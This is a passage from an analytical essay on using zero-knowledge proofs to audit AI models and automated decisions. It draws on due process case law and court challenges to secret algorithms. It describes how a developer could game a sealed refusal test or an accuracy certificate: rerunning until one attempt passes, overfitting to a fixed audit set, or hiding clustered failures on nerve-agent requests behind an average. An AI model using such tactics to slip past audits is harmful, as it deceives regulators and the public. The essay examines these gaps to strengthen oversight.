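Finally, the researcher may have evidence from elsewhere (z in the argument). The proof neither strengthens nor weakens this evidence, but the seals can make it much stronger. Suppose an employee of the tester leaks request 417 together with its random number and the ten or so hashes that link it to C_T. Anyone can then confirm that the request belonged to the official set, and the tester cannot deny it. If the employee leaks only the text, the researcher can allege that the request belonged to the set but cannot prove it from the leak.

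### Is the sealed evidence genuine?

A valid proof rules out errors in only one of the four places where a verdict can go wrong, the calculation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies zero-knowledge proofs to the training of language models, states that a dishonest developer cannot swap in weights it did not seal, change the declared architecture, or claim a score that the sealed weights do not reach on the stated test. According to *Sable*, FlashProve provides even this assurance only for a whole-number version of the model.

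These guarantees cover only the committed files, and someone has to commit the right ones. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can, by itself, ensure that a log matches what happened. They mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016, accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Their system would make this kind of fraud much harder, since a forged order would have no matching commitment from a judge. But if an agency and a company conspired, they could post nothing, or post false entries that agreed with one another, and every proof would be valid. For that case, Frankle and colleagues propose that the judge check that the proper records were on the ledger when the data turns up as evidence in a trial.

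In the refusal test, someone has to vouch that C_M is the seal on the model the company sells. The verifier compares C_M with an official record, and whoever keeps that record can make the wrong model look like the right one. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes it as a conflict of interest for a public agency to use an AI system and also maintain the reference list for checking it. The paper favors having a regulator or another independent body keep the list.

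The labels on the answers are a harder problem. In the refusal test, the grader G is a program, so the company can prove that it ran G correctly, but many judgements don't come from programs. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, study claims whose truth depends on an outside source, such as a person's judgement or a laboratory test. In one of their examples, an AI system concludes from an employee's medical records that he is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to check this without seeing the records, but the conclusion depends on what a physician would say about them. In another, a drug company claims that a secret molecule has certain properties, and a possible partner wants to check the claim.

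Zero-knowledge checking has been proved impossible in general for claims like these, however long the checker works. A simplified version of the proof uses a huge table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test. The drug company claims to know a molecule that passes all the tests. A cheat could pick a molecule at random, invent a full set of passes for it, and otherwise behave exactly as an honest company would. The partner could catch the cheat only by looking up a real result for that molecule, which requires knowing which molecule it is. So either the cheat can fool her, or an honest company has to reveal its molecule.

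The result is limited because its proof treats the test results as independent coin flips, while real laboratory results and medical opinions have patterns. It shows that no method works for every such claim, but a method may still work for a particular one. The impossibility also applies to debate, a proposed form of AI oversight in which two systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

Chiesa and colleagues also offer a solution in which the outside source signs its answers. The physician signs each opinion with a private key. The AI system then proves that it holds a set of records, questions and signed opinions that together support "fit to work at heights". Checking a signature is an ordinary calculation, so a standard zero-knowledge proof can cover it, and the employer sees neither the records nor the questions. However, everyone has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers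 and to keep the key safe.

If people graded the answers in the refusal test, they could sign their labels too. The public would then know that the holders of the graders' keys had labelled 985 answers as refusals. But if six of those labels were wrong, the model should have failed, even though the signatures were genuine and the proof was valid. Similarly, Aisha's bank could hold a salary record that has her employer's genuine signature but is a year old. A signature shows who supplied a piece of evidence, so a challenger knows whom to question, but the evidence can still be mistaken or out of date.

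### Is anything missing?

A proof about sealed files cannot show that there are no other files. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of checking whether countries obey rules on large-scale AI into two main tasks. The first is to verify that the computing each country declares follows the rules, and much of this might be done with cryptography or secure hardware. The second is to verify that nobody is running anything undeclared. For this, the paper suggests accounting for the use of every known data centre and looking for hidden ones through whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. None of these methods resembles a proof, and their effectiveness is uncertain. Whistleblowing, for instance, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

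The equivalent in the refusal test is an unannounced run. The earlier model with a long-run refusal rate of 97.8% passes more than a third of the time, so it would have roughly a 90% chance of passing at least once in five attempts on fresh sets. The company could then publish only the proof for a passing attempt, and that proof would be valid. To rule this out, the tester would have to announce each attempt before it starts, and the public would need some reason to believe that no others took place.

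Evidence can also be genuine and as complete as described, yet still unrepresentative. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a dishonest provider can obtain a valid certificate of over 99% accuracy on an audit dataset for a model that scores under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. They stress that the cryptography in earlier schemes is not broken. It guarantees a fixed statement about a particular dataset, but people who rely on a certificate want to know how the model will behave on new cases. The researchers judged six of the nine published schemes they examined to be at least partly vulnerable.

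The remedy is to make the test data independent of both the model and its training data. Once the company has committed to its model, the auditor draws fresh cases at random, and then they produce the proof. The order matters for the same reason it did when the parties sealed the refusal test. A public benchmark would not be independent even if everyone sealed their files in the right order, because the company could have studied it for years.

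With independent data, ordinary statistics can connect the audit to future behaviour. In the scheme that Luck and colleagues give for accuracy, an auditor who wants an error rate of at most t passes any model whose error rate on n fresh cases is at most t + δ. The chance of failing a model whose true rate is within t is at most 2e^(−2nδ²), and so is the chance of passing one whose true rate is above t + 2δ. For example, if t is 5%, δ is 2 percentage points and n is 10,000, the auditor passes models with a measured error rate of up to 7%. The chance of failing a model that meets the 5% limit is then below one in a thousand, as is the chance of passing one whose true rate is over 9%. Halving δ while keeping the same bounds on these chances takes 40,000 cases.

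Audits that need this many test cases can quickly use up a secret supply. If the company builds the proof, it sees the test cases, and Luck and colleagues think an audit is unlikely to be secure if it reuses cases that the company has largely learned. AILuminate's 12,000 private prompts in a given language would be enough for only one audit of 10,000. An enclave that keeps the prompts from the company would let the tester use them again, which is a good practical reason to accept the extra trust that enclaves require. In either case, the guarantee covers only cases like those the auditor draws. For example, statistics from polite requests in English don't cover users who write abusive ones in Tagalog.

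### When a model that fails can pass

A model can also be unsuited to a case even when the proof is valid. A hospital could prove that it ran its sealed model correctly on Yaojun's record, and the prediction would still not account for his thalassaemia. Yaojun knows that he has the condition and can tell someone, but in a safety audit, the person who could supply the missing fact may not know that it matters, or even that the audit took place.

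A rule can be inadequate on a much larger scale without anyone outside noticing. In the earlier example, the model refused 985 of 1,000 requests. If 20 of the 1,000 were about nerve agents and all 15 failures were among them, the model answered 75% of the nerve agent requests and still passed. It would have passed even if it had answered all 20.

If 15 failures landed at random among 1,000 requests, we would expect only 0.3 of them in any particular 20, so this clustering is not bad luck. The model has a serious weakness in one area, and the rule hides it by averaging over all the requests. An outsider cannot distinguish this model's proof from the proof for a model with 15 minor slips scattered across many topics, because the simulator can imitate either one using only the public statement, which is "at least 980" in both cases.

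The obvious fix is to require 98% on every hazard separately. With 20 requests per hazard, the model would have to refuse all 20, since 19 is only 95%. But a model that refuses nine requests in ten would still refuse all 20 about 12% of the time, so the tester would also need many more requests for each hazard. Someone has to decide whether the stricter rule is worth the extra testing, and a proof that the model met the old rule doesn't help them decide.

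Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Even if inspectors could reliably verify that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, or that the model scored below a set level on a risk test, a separate analysis would have to show that these technical rules address the policy concern behind them. Baker and colleagues leave that analysis largely to others and concentrate on verification. This division of research is sensible, but it means a country could prove that it complied with every rule in a treaty and still build what the treaty was meant to prevent.

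In that case, the public can at least read the rule. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) addresses American national security law, where some of the rules that bind government agencies are themselves classified. It proposes a system in which an agency seals its records and anyone can check a proof that the records comply with the rules, while both the records and the rules stay hidden. In the notation used earlier, the rule moves from the public statement x to the secret witness w.

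If the refusal test worked this way, the published statement would be "the sealed model met the sealed standard on the sealed requests". The standard might be 98% or 10%. The researcher couldn't tell which from the proof, so she couldn't argue that the standard was too low.

The system still prevents backdating, so an agency could not invent a rule afterwards to excuse what it had done. Kroll and colleagues valued sealed rules because they tie decisions to "a specific predetermined policy rather than the arbitrary whim of a decisionmaker". But *Secret Law* (2018), a law review article, counts the loss of democratic accountability and participation among the objections to secret law. Cryptography cannot resolve that objection, since people cannot vote against a rule they have never read. Goldwasser and Park begin with a passage from Kafka about people who are "ruled by laws that one does not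 know", though they are convinced that the nobles administer those laws scrupulously. A zero-knowledge proof could show that they are right about the nobles without revealing the laws to them.

### Is a narrow guarantee better than none?

Defenders of these methods can accept all of this and reply that the realistic alternative is worse. Bamberger and colleagues illustrate the danger of disclosure with a lawsuit by TargetSmart, an American political data firm that gave its code and client information to a supposed investor. According to the complaint, the investor represented TargetSmart's main competitor and leaked the information to it, despite a non-disclosure agreement. A company that knows of such cases will probably disclose nothing, and the public will then have to rely on the company's own claims.

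The defenders do not generally claim that a proof replaces judgement, either. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), which applies the ZKMLOps framework to a financial risk audit, describes the proofs as evidence of "specific computational properties", which an auditor then assesses against the legal requirements. On this view, a proof's inability to judge a rule is not a defect, because proofs are not meant to do that.

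The reply is right when the alternative is a bare "pass". A proof then rules out a class of errors and frauds, and by the simulator argument, a challenger who has the proof can still do everything she could have done without it. How much this helps depends on where the errors are. In the refusal test, counting 1,000 labels is the easiest step to get right. Writing representative requests, labelling the answers and choosing the threshold are harder, and the proof covers none of them. The proof helps much more when the main worry is that a company will secretly swap one model for another.

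People may also think a valid proof shows more than it does. Luck and colleagues warn that guarantees tied to a single audit can create "a false sense of security". A reviewer may well look again at a verdict that rests on the tester's word after learning that a researcher's own 500 requests got a refusal rate of only 94%, but may be tempted to dismiss her result if the verdict comes with a mathematical proof, even though the proof doesn't show whether the sealed requests were too easy. Publishing what was proved in plain language beside the verdict would help, because readers are more likely to question "this model refused at least 980 of 1,000 requests that nobody outside the tester and the company has seen" than "cryptographically verified".

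The reply is weakest when the proof replaces a person who used to look at the evidence. An auditor who reads the requests and answers might miscount them, but would very likely notice that 15 of the 20 answers about nerve agents contained instructions. If the regulator saves money by having that auditor check the proof instead, the count will be correct, but nobody will read the answers.

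## Why does due process usually require that evidence be shown?

In American law, someone who loses a job or an income because of a government decision usually has a right to see the evidence for it. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the government to take a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and courts decide what that process must include. Courts have given more than one reason for requiring disclosure, and a zero-knowledge proof addresses some of them much better than others.

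### The right to answer the evidence

William Greene was the general manager of ERCO, a company that built equipment for the American armed forces. In April 1953 the Secretary of the Navy withdrew his access to secret information without a hearing, and ERCO had to dismiss him. He became a draftsman in an architectural firm, where the best salary he could get was $4,400 a year, down from $18,000. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) describes what happened when he tried to clear his name.

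The allegations against Greene concerned his former wife's politics and the people he had associated with between 1942 and 1947. One concerned a dinner that several Supreme Court justices had also attended. At a hearing in 1954, a security board questioned Greene using statements from informants, including people who called themselves his friends. He never saw the statements and could not question the people who had made them. The board had not met the informants either, and relied on investigators' summaries. Greene could deny the general charge, but he had no way to find out whether a particular friend had misremembered a conversation or held a grudge.

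Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when the government seriously injures someone because of its findings of fact, it must disclose its evidence "so that he has an opportunity to show that it is untrue". He thought this especially important for testimony, since witnesses may have faulty memories or bad motives.

Later courts often quote this principle, but the Court did not decide that the Constitution gave Greene a right to the reports. He won because neither the President nor Congress had explicitly authorised hearings of this kind. That left the government free to argue in later cases that national security justified an exception.

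In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires a state to disclose its evidence before it stops someone's welfare payments. New York City used to send recipients a letter with its reasons and give them seven days to ask a senior official for a review. They could write to that official but not appear in person or question anyone. One of the people who sued, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing drug counselling. He disputed the evidence, saying that he did not use drugs. Another, Altagracia Guzman, feared losing hers because she would not help the city sue her estranged husband. She disputed how the city applied its policy, saying that it did not cover her situation.

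The Court held that recipients like these must get adequate notice of the reasons and a chance to speak to the decision maker in person and question hostile witnesses. They may bring a lawyer. The decision maker must be impartial, rely only on the rules and on evidence presented at the hearing, and say which evidence mattered. The hearing can otherwise be informal.

A sealed file would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that a decision rest on evidence presented at the hearing. An official could run a verifier in front of DeJesus and show him that the proof was valid, but neither of them would have seen the record of his alleged drug use.

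These rights also have limits that matter for AI audits. Bellovin points out in the lecture slides *Contestability* that the government needs due process to act against an individual but not to enact a law. Due process therefore does little to help people argue that a general rule is inadequate. It is even less help to a researcher who thinks a chatbot's "pass" was too generous, because the government has taken nothing from her. The Constitution also does not bind a private bank like Aisha's, so its customers depend on ordinary legislation. By March 2024, twelve American states had laws on some automated decisions by businesses, but Landau and colleagues found that none of these laws let consumers challenge a decision's accuracy.

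### How much process is enough?

Justice Hugo Black dissented in *Goldberg*. He complained that the majority had simply weighed the recipient's interest against the government's, and that nobody could tell how the next such weighing would come out. Six years later the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) what courts should weigh:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
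- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after a state agency concluded that he had recovered. He wanted a hearing before the payments stopped, as welfare recipients had won in *Goldberg*. The Court refused, reasoning that disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so losing them usually causes less hardship than losing welfare, and that medical reports are easier to judge on paper than a witness's honesty. Eldridge could still have a hearing after the payments stopped, and would receive the missed payments if he won, but the process took more than a year. Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that the Eldridges had already lost their house and furniture and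 were sleeping in one bed.

In *Mathews*, Eldridge was asking for an earlier hearing, not for the evidence, most of which was already open to him. Before stopping a payment, the agency summarised its evidence and let the recipient reply. Recipients could not read their own medical reports, but any representative, even a friend or relative, could read the whole file for them. The Court counted this access as a safeguard against mistakes and as a reason why an earlier hearing was unnecessary. It also described the essence of due process as "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it". People sometimes treat *Mathews* as permission to trade disclosure for efficiency, but courts that cite it to justify closing a file are removing one of the safeguards that made its result tolerable.

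### Weighing a proof

Suppose the agency had used a sealed program to decide Eldridge's case and had sent him a zero-knowledge proof that the program, run on his sealed file, returned "no longer disabled". He runs the verifier, and it accepts the proof.

The first factor does not change, since he loses the same income whether or not the proof is valid.

The second factor depends on where the agency's mistakes come from. The proof all but eliminates errors of calculation. It rules out a program that skipped a page of the file or a clerk who ran last year's version. But the file might contain another man's X-ray or lack a letter from Eldridge's doctor, and Eldridge would be in a better position than anyone to notice. Bellovin describes a real case in which Michigan denied Walter Barry public assistance because a database wrongly listed an outstanding felony warrant against him. Barry won in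 court. If the database had been sealed, a proof that the state had looked him up correctly would have been valid even though the record was false.

The program might also fail to match the legal standard. Eldridge's eligibility depended on whether someone of his age, education and work experience could do any substantial job in the national economy. If the program ignored his education, the proof would still be valid, even though the calculation left out a factor the law requires. Landau and colleagues argue that a person must be able to present any factor relevant to the legal standard, even if the automated process never considered it. Their example is "medical necessity", which a patient may be able to show in ways the programmers did not anticipate.

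According to figures in *Mathews*, the agency and its reviewers eventually reversed 12.2% of all benefit denials. If a tenth of those reversals corrected errors of calculation, proofs that prevented all such errors would have lowered the rate to about 11%. The true share is unknown, but medical disputes probably outnumbered arithmetical ones. In 30% to 40% of the appeals in fiscal year 1973, the recipient had a fresh medical examination, which would have been unnecessary if only the arithmetic had been in dispute.

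Sealing the file would also make reversal rates understate an agency's mistakes. Eldridge's supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6% for one group of appeals, while the government preferred 3.3%, which counted later reversals as a share of all denials. The Court gave neither figure much weight, partly because recipients could keep adding evidence to an open file, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been careless. If the file were sealed, the reversal rate would fall even if the agency made just as many mistakes, because people who cannot see an error are less likely to appeal and less likely to win. An official could then use the lower rate to argue that nobody needs to see the file.

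The third factor is easier to apply to each sealed item separately. The agency has hardly any legitimate interest in hiding Eldridge's own medical records from him, and copying them is cheap. It may have a better reason to hide the program, for instance if publishing it would teach people how to fake a disability, and a better one still to hide other claimants' records. On these facts, I expect the three factors to favour showing him his file and the reasons for the program's answer, but to leave open whether he needs the program itself.

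The sealed refusal test is a harder case because the tester has a good reason to hide the evidence from the party judged. Suppose the count is 979, one below the pass mark, and the regulator bars the company from selling its model. If the model had actually refused 980 requests, a grader that mistook one refusal in a thousand for an answer, and never mistook an answer for a refusal, would fail it more than 60% of the time. Letting the company read the 21 requests its model supposedly answered might settle the dispute, but those requests, about 2% of the test, could not be reused. That loss is reasonable for one appeal, though a company that failed repeatedly could collect a useful sample of the questions.

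### Accuracy and dignity

*Mathews* treats a hearing mainly as a way to avoid mistakes. If a wrong decision causes a person a loss L and happens with probability p, a safeguard that costs c per case is worthwhile when it lowers p by more than c/L. The second factor follows this logic, though the Court never wrote such a formula and warned that money alone does not decide the question.

On this view, a strong enough proof could replace a hearing about the calculation. Suppose a cheat has a 2^−100 chance of getting a false proof accepted, and wrongly losing his benefits would cost Eldridge $10,000. A hearing that only rechecked the arithmetic would then save him, on average, far less than a trillionth of a cent. A bug in the verifier is a much bigger risk in practice, but outside experts can look for bugs once for everyone, and Eldridge would gain little by repeating the search.

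In the year of the decision, the Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw criticised the Court for concentrating on technique instead of asking what values due process serves (*The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*). He developed an answer in a 1985 book, which Cass (1986) reviewed in *Due Process in the Administrative State*. Mashaw agreed that accuracy matters, but held that due process protects something more basic, "the preconditions for moral agency and self-respect". On this view, which scholars call a dignitary account, officials owe a person reasons she can understand and a part in the decision because they should treat her as someone who can answer for herself.

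The two accounts would lead to different conclusions about a machine that never made mistakes. If accuracy were the only purpose of a hearing, nobody could object if the machine stopped Eldridge's benefits without explanation. A defender of dignity would say that the agency still owed him an explanation and a chance to reply. No proof that the decision was correct can fulfill that duty, because Eldridge takes no part in making the proof and doesn't learn from it why he lost.

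A proof would still address part of Mashaw's concern. He wanted to prevent officials from using state power to "subject any person to the will of another", and one protection he named was the use of general, impersonal rules. A proof that the agency applied a rule it had sealed in advance is good evidence that no official singled Eldridge out. But it would be odd to say the agency treated Eldridge with respect if he could verify that a rule had bound the official without being able to find out what the rule was.

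It is hard to decide how much disclosure dignity requires. Cass objects that Mashaw offers no obvious way to weigh one claim to respect against another. Mashaw counts privacy among the dignitary values, so a claimant's wish to see how the agency treated her neighbours conflicts with their claim to respect. Dignity strongly supports letting her see her own file and hear the reasons for the decision, but gives much weaker support for letting her see her neighbours' files.

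American courts have recognised both purposes but attach different remedies to them. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of two pupils whose schools had suspended them without a proper hearing. The pupils argued that due process also protects a "feeling of just treatment", and the school officials did not deny it. The Court held that the right to a hearing does not depend on whether the suspension was deserved. But if the suspensions were justified, the pupils could recover no more than a dollar in nominal damages unless they proved that the lack of a hearing had itself harmed them.

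### Do people care about being heard?

Psychologists have tried to separate the two purposes by letting people speak after a decision is final. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley had 179 undergraduates work towards performance goals that an experimenter set. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the goal, some only after the choice was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke, although their opinions could not have improved the goal.

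The order of the results supports both accounts. People value influence, since speaking early did better than speaking late, but they also value a hearing that has no influence. The second finding is a concern for anyone designing an appeals process, because an agency could make people feel better about a sealed verdict by listening politely and changing nothing, and they would still be unable to contest it.

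In a more recent experiment, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people algorithmic loan decisions. They varied the stakes and whether the process included an explanation, human oversight or a way to contest the result. Explanations improved people's opinion of the information they received, and a way to contest the result made the procedure seem fairer. The study found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) suggests, based on this result, that the mere presence of a human overseer may not be enough.

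Failing to find an effect does not show that there is none, and people judging an imaginary loan may react differently from people who have lost a house. Neither experiment tested a cryptographic proof. Still, the loan study gives some reason to doubt that the public will accept a sealed verdict merely because an official has looked at the evidence. The experiments also measure how fair a procedure feels, which is a poor guide to how often it goes wrong, since Greene's second board could have seemed fair and still have believed a lying informant.

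### What should an automated decision disclose?

Legal scholars have applied these ideas to computers for nearly two decades, and they disagree about how much a challenger needs to see. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argued that automated systems should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that agencies should release their source code. She cited Colorado, where programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. She also thought that the *Mathews* test undervalues examining software, because fixing one faulty rule can correct thousands of decisions. *Adaptable Due Process* similarly suggests that courts may need to reweigh the test's three factors now that automated cut-offs are hard to challenge and legal help is scarcer.

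Crawford and Schultz extended the idea to private companies in *Big Data and Due Process* (2014). They proposed that people learn when a prediction has affected them and be able to challenge the data and the reasoning before a neutral arbiter. If a company had a good reason for secrecy, the arbiter could examine the system on the challenger's behalf. This arrangement depends on how good the arbiter is, whereas Citron's public code would let anyone look for errors.

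*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) compares existing rights to contest decisions by whether the law sets detailed procedural rules or only a general standard, and by whether it also gives the challenger substantive grounds on which to win. A challenger without such grounds could lose even after receiving the entire file.

Landau and colleagues would vary the amount of disclosure with the case. Everyone should get a notice explaining how the agency reached its decision and what they would have to present to contest it. If that is not enough, their advocates may need to examine the methods, code and data with expert help. An agency should also be able to reproduce any of its decisions, which requires careful records of each version of the system. Cryptographic seals would be very useful for this.

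Other writers think a record of the individual decision is too narrow. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that explanations should also cover why an organisation built and deployed the system. *Position: AI's Growing Due Process Problem* (2025) goes furthest, arguing that AI in its current form cannot guarantee due process because nobody can adequately explain its decisions and trade secrecy blocks the little that experts could find out. Landau and colleagues would rule out only techniques that are incompatible with contesting a decision, and think good design can make the rest contestable.

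A zero-knowledge proof would settle only a small part of this dispute, because a challenger would still need the source code, or a very good description of it, to discover that the code misstates the law. In Colorado, a proof for each decision would have confirmed that the computer applied the 900 incorrect rules exactly as written.

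## How have challenges to secret algorithms fared in court?

None of the best-known court cases about secret algorithms involved a zero-knowledge proof, but for each case one can ask what the challenger wanted to know and whether a valid proof would have shown it.

### A survey of 168 cases

Stewart focuses on evidence, one of the five things a challenger needs, and surveys 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which an algorithm played a material part in a decision against someone. The cases concern jobs, housing, health care, criminal justice, government benefits, credit and insurance, and online platforms.

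Stewart began with about 800 search results from two legal databases, then added enforcement actions by American regulators and cases from journalists, academic surveys and campaign groups. Stewart included a case if somebody had contested the decision through formal channels and the case had an outcome or enough history to classify it.

Challengers had "full" access to the evidence if they obtained the inputs, the outputs, and either the algorithm's logic or enough comparable cases to argue from. They had "partial" access if they saw only outputs or could infer patterns from overall figures. A win meant a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's formal finding, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

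| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Ongoing | Resolved cases won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with at least some access to the evidence won 101 of 109 resolved cases, compared with one of 11 for those with none. That one win came through politics, when California reversed mass lockouts from its benefits system in 2021 after a public outcry. Explanations seem to have made little difference, since all four challengers who received detailed explanations but no evidence lost.

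The six losses with full access were all lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes them to Section 230, an American law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. On this account, a challenger needs both the evidence and a claim that the law recognises. The second requirement is real, but these cases are a poor test of whether evidence helps, because the plaintiffs probably never examined the platforms' code. Courts dismissed the suits early, after asking whether the plaintiffs would have a claim even if everything they alleged were true. Section 230 also did not decide two of the six. The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Twitter v. Taamneh* under an anti-terrorism statute, and sent *Gonzalez v. Google* back without ruling on Section 230.

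The gap between 93% and 9% does not show how many of the losing challengers would have won if they had seen the evidence. Lawyers turn away clients whose claims they cannot prove. Challengers who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop the case before it counts as a loss. A judge may order disclosure because the claim already looks strong, and a company may settle to avoid embarrassment. Government agencies had access in every resolved case they brought, but they can choose their cases and pay for experts. Stewart acknowledges all this and calls the finding diagnostic, not causal.

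The coding adds further doubt. Stewart coded every case alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and gave 47 the same access rating. That shows consistency, but a second reading by the same person would not expose a bias present in the first. A bigger problem is one rule for borderline cases. Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, such as that the system penalised applicants over 50, and as having none if they could only say that it was biased. People with specific claims are more likely to win anyway, so the rule would link access to winning even if access itself made no difference. Stewart also names lack of evidence as the main obstacle in 126 of the 168 cases, but only 28 challengers ended up with none, so most challengers who faced that obstacle must have overcome it at least in part.

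The number of resolved cases without access also varies, from 11 in the main comparison to 13 in other tables and 14 in the full case list, where challengers lost 13. The list omits a well-known Houston case in which teachers got a favourable settlement without being able to check their scores. It also records the challengers of SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system, as having "full" access, although the court could not verify how the system worked. Counting both as wins without access would make three wins in 16, or 19%. That is still far below 93%, but secrecy was a large part of why the challengers won in both cases, and Stewart's two gates do not allow for this.

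People who challenge public bodies may also get evidence more often than the survey's losing cases suggest. In *Access to Algorithms*, Bloch-Wehba (2020) reviewed American disputes over automated government decisions and found that litigants had repeatedly obtained key information about how the systems worked.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

A proof would have helped most in Houston, where the school district rated many of its teachers from 2011 to 2015 partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. EVAAS compares the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the statewide average. It divides the teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorts the result into five bands. The district treated a result of −2.00 or lower as "ineffective" and aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers in that band.

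SAS kept its code secret from the district as well as from the teachers, and the district never audited the scores. The teachers' expert saw much more of the code than any individual teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores. Bloch-Wehba recommends public-records laws because anyone can use them, including journalists, but the district cited trade secrets when it refused repeated requests under the state's law.

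The teachers and their union asked a federal court to stop the district from using the scores to end contracts. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to throw out their claim that the procedure was unfair. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. An appeals court had overturned their dismissals because, although they could question the laboratory's director, the urine samples no longer existed and nobody could retest them. Smith held that the teachers likewise had to be able to test their scores for themselves. If an agency cannot give people due process while it uses a secret algorithm, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", so SAS would not have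 to publish anything.

Under Smith's narrow definition, a score was accurate if SAS had calculated it according to its own algorithm, from the right data, using properly tested software that worked. A zero-knowledge proof could establish the first of these conditions. It would also help because every teacher's EVAAS score depends on everyone else's. To rerun the calculation, a teacher would need test results for children all over Texas, and the children's privacy is a good reason not to give her those results.

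Suppose the state sealed all the results in a Merkle tree and let each teacher open the entries for her own students. She could check that they listed the right children with the right marks, and the proof would show that the program had used those entries. If most teachers did this, together they would check most of the data without any of them seeing all of it. The proof would have to be precise, because a teacher who scores −1.99 gets a better rating than one who scores −2.01, and a proof about a rounded calculation could confirm the wrong rating.

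It is unclear whether a judge would accept this as the teachers' own test. In the drug case, proof that the laboratory had run its machine correctly would not have shown whose urine it had tested. Teachers who could open their part of the data would be in a stronger position than the controllers, but they would still need a remedy. The district told them that it could not correct one teacher's score without paying SAS to analyse the whole district again, which might change everybody else's rating.

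The teachers lost their separate argument that the scores were too biased and erratic to measure good teaching. The Constitution requires only a rational connection between a policy and its purpose, and Smith thought this left governments free to use "blunt tools". Education Week (2017) reported that the parties settled in October 2017. According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, the settlement meant Houston could no longer use such scores to dismiss teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

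### Does the code match the method?

In a New Jersey murder case, the defence doubted the DNA analysis program used by the prosecution. Police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett in 2017 after a shooting that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. They found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had taken. Some of the DNA samples were unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private laboratory. Its program, TrueAllele, uses a statistical model to compare how well the data fit the suspect with how well they fit an unrelated person. The analysis identified Pickett as a source of DNA on both the gun and the mask.

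Before a jury could hear the result, the trial judge had to decide whether scientists in the field generally accepted the method. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code and for the records of its design, testing and bugs. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, replied that one person would need eight and a half years to read the roughly 170,000 lines of code. He also said that more than 30 studies had already validated the program. Two academics who filed a brief counted 36 such studies and found that company insiders or law enforcement agencies had taken part in 35 of them.

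Cybergenetics did offer to let the defence expert read the code on an isolated computer, under video surveillance, taking notes only by hand. He would not be allowed to run the program, and he would automatically owe $1 million for any breach of the terms. He said these restrictions would prevent a rigorous review.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered access to a company's source code under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," the court wrote. A defendant seeking the code must first show a particular need for it. The judge then considers, among other things, how specific the request is and how to protect the company's property.

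A proof that the sealed program had produced the reported figure from Pickett's data would have shown which version the laboratory ran. The version mattered because Upturn, a group that filed a brief, said that it was newer than any in the validation studies. But the proof would not have shown whether the code carried out the published method, which was the main complaint. The court cited FST, a DNA program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge released its code, reviewers found that it did not work as intended. The two academics said that it contained an undisclosed function that tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. A valid proof could still have accompanied every result that FST produced with that function.

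The court also mentioned coding errors in STRmix, a competing program. STRmix (2021) responded that some statements about its software in the briefs to the court were incorrect, so that example is weaker than the one from New York.

A proof would be more useful if it showed that a result followed from the published method instead of the company's code. Independent experts could turn the method into a precise specification, and Cybergenetics could then prove that Pickett's result followed from it while keeping its program secret. As with FlashProve, someone would still have to check that the specification matched the published papers. The defence could still argue that the method was unreliable for small or mixed samples, even when correctly programmed.

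### When courts presume that the computer works

Pickett's prosecutors had to show that their software was reliable. English law instead presumed that software was reliable, which contributed to one of the worst miscarriages of justice in British history. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, and often prosecuted. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon.

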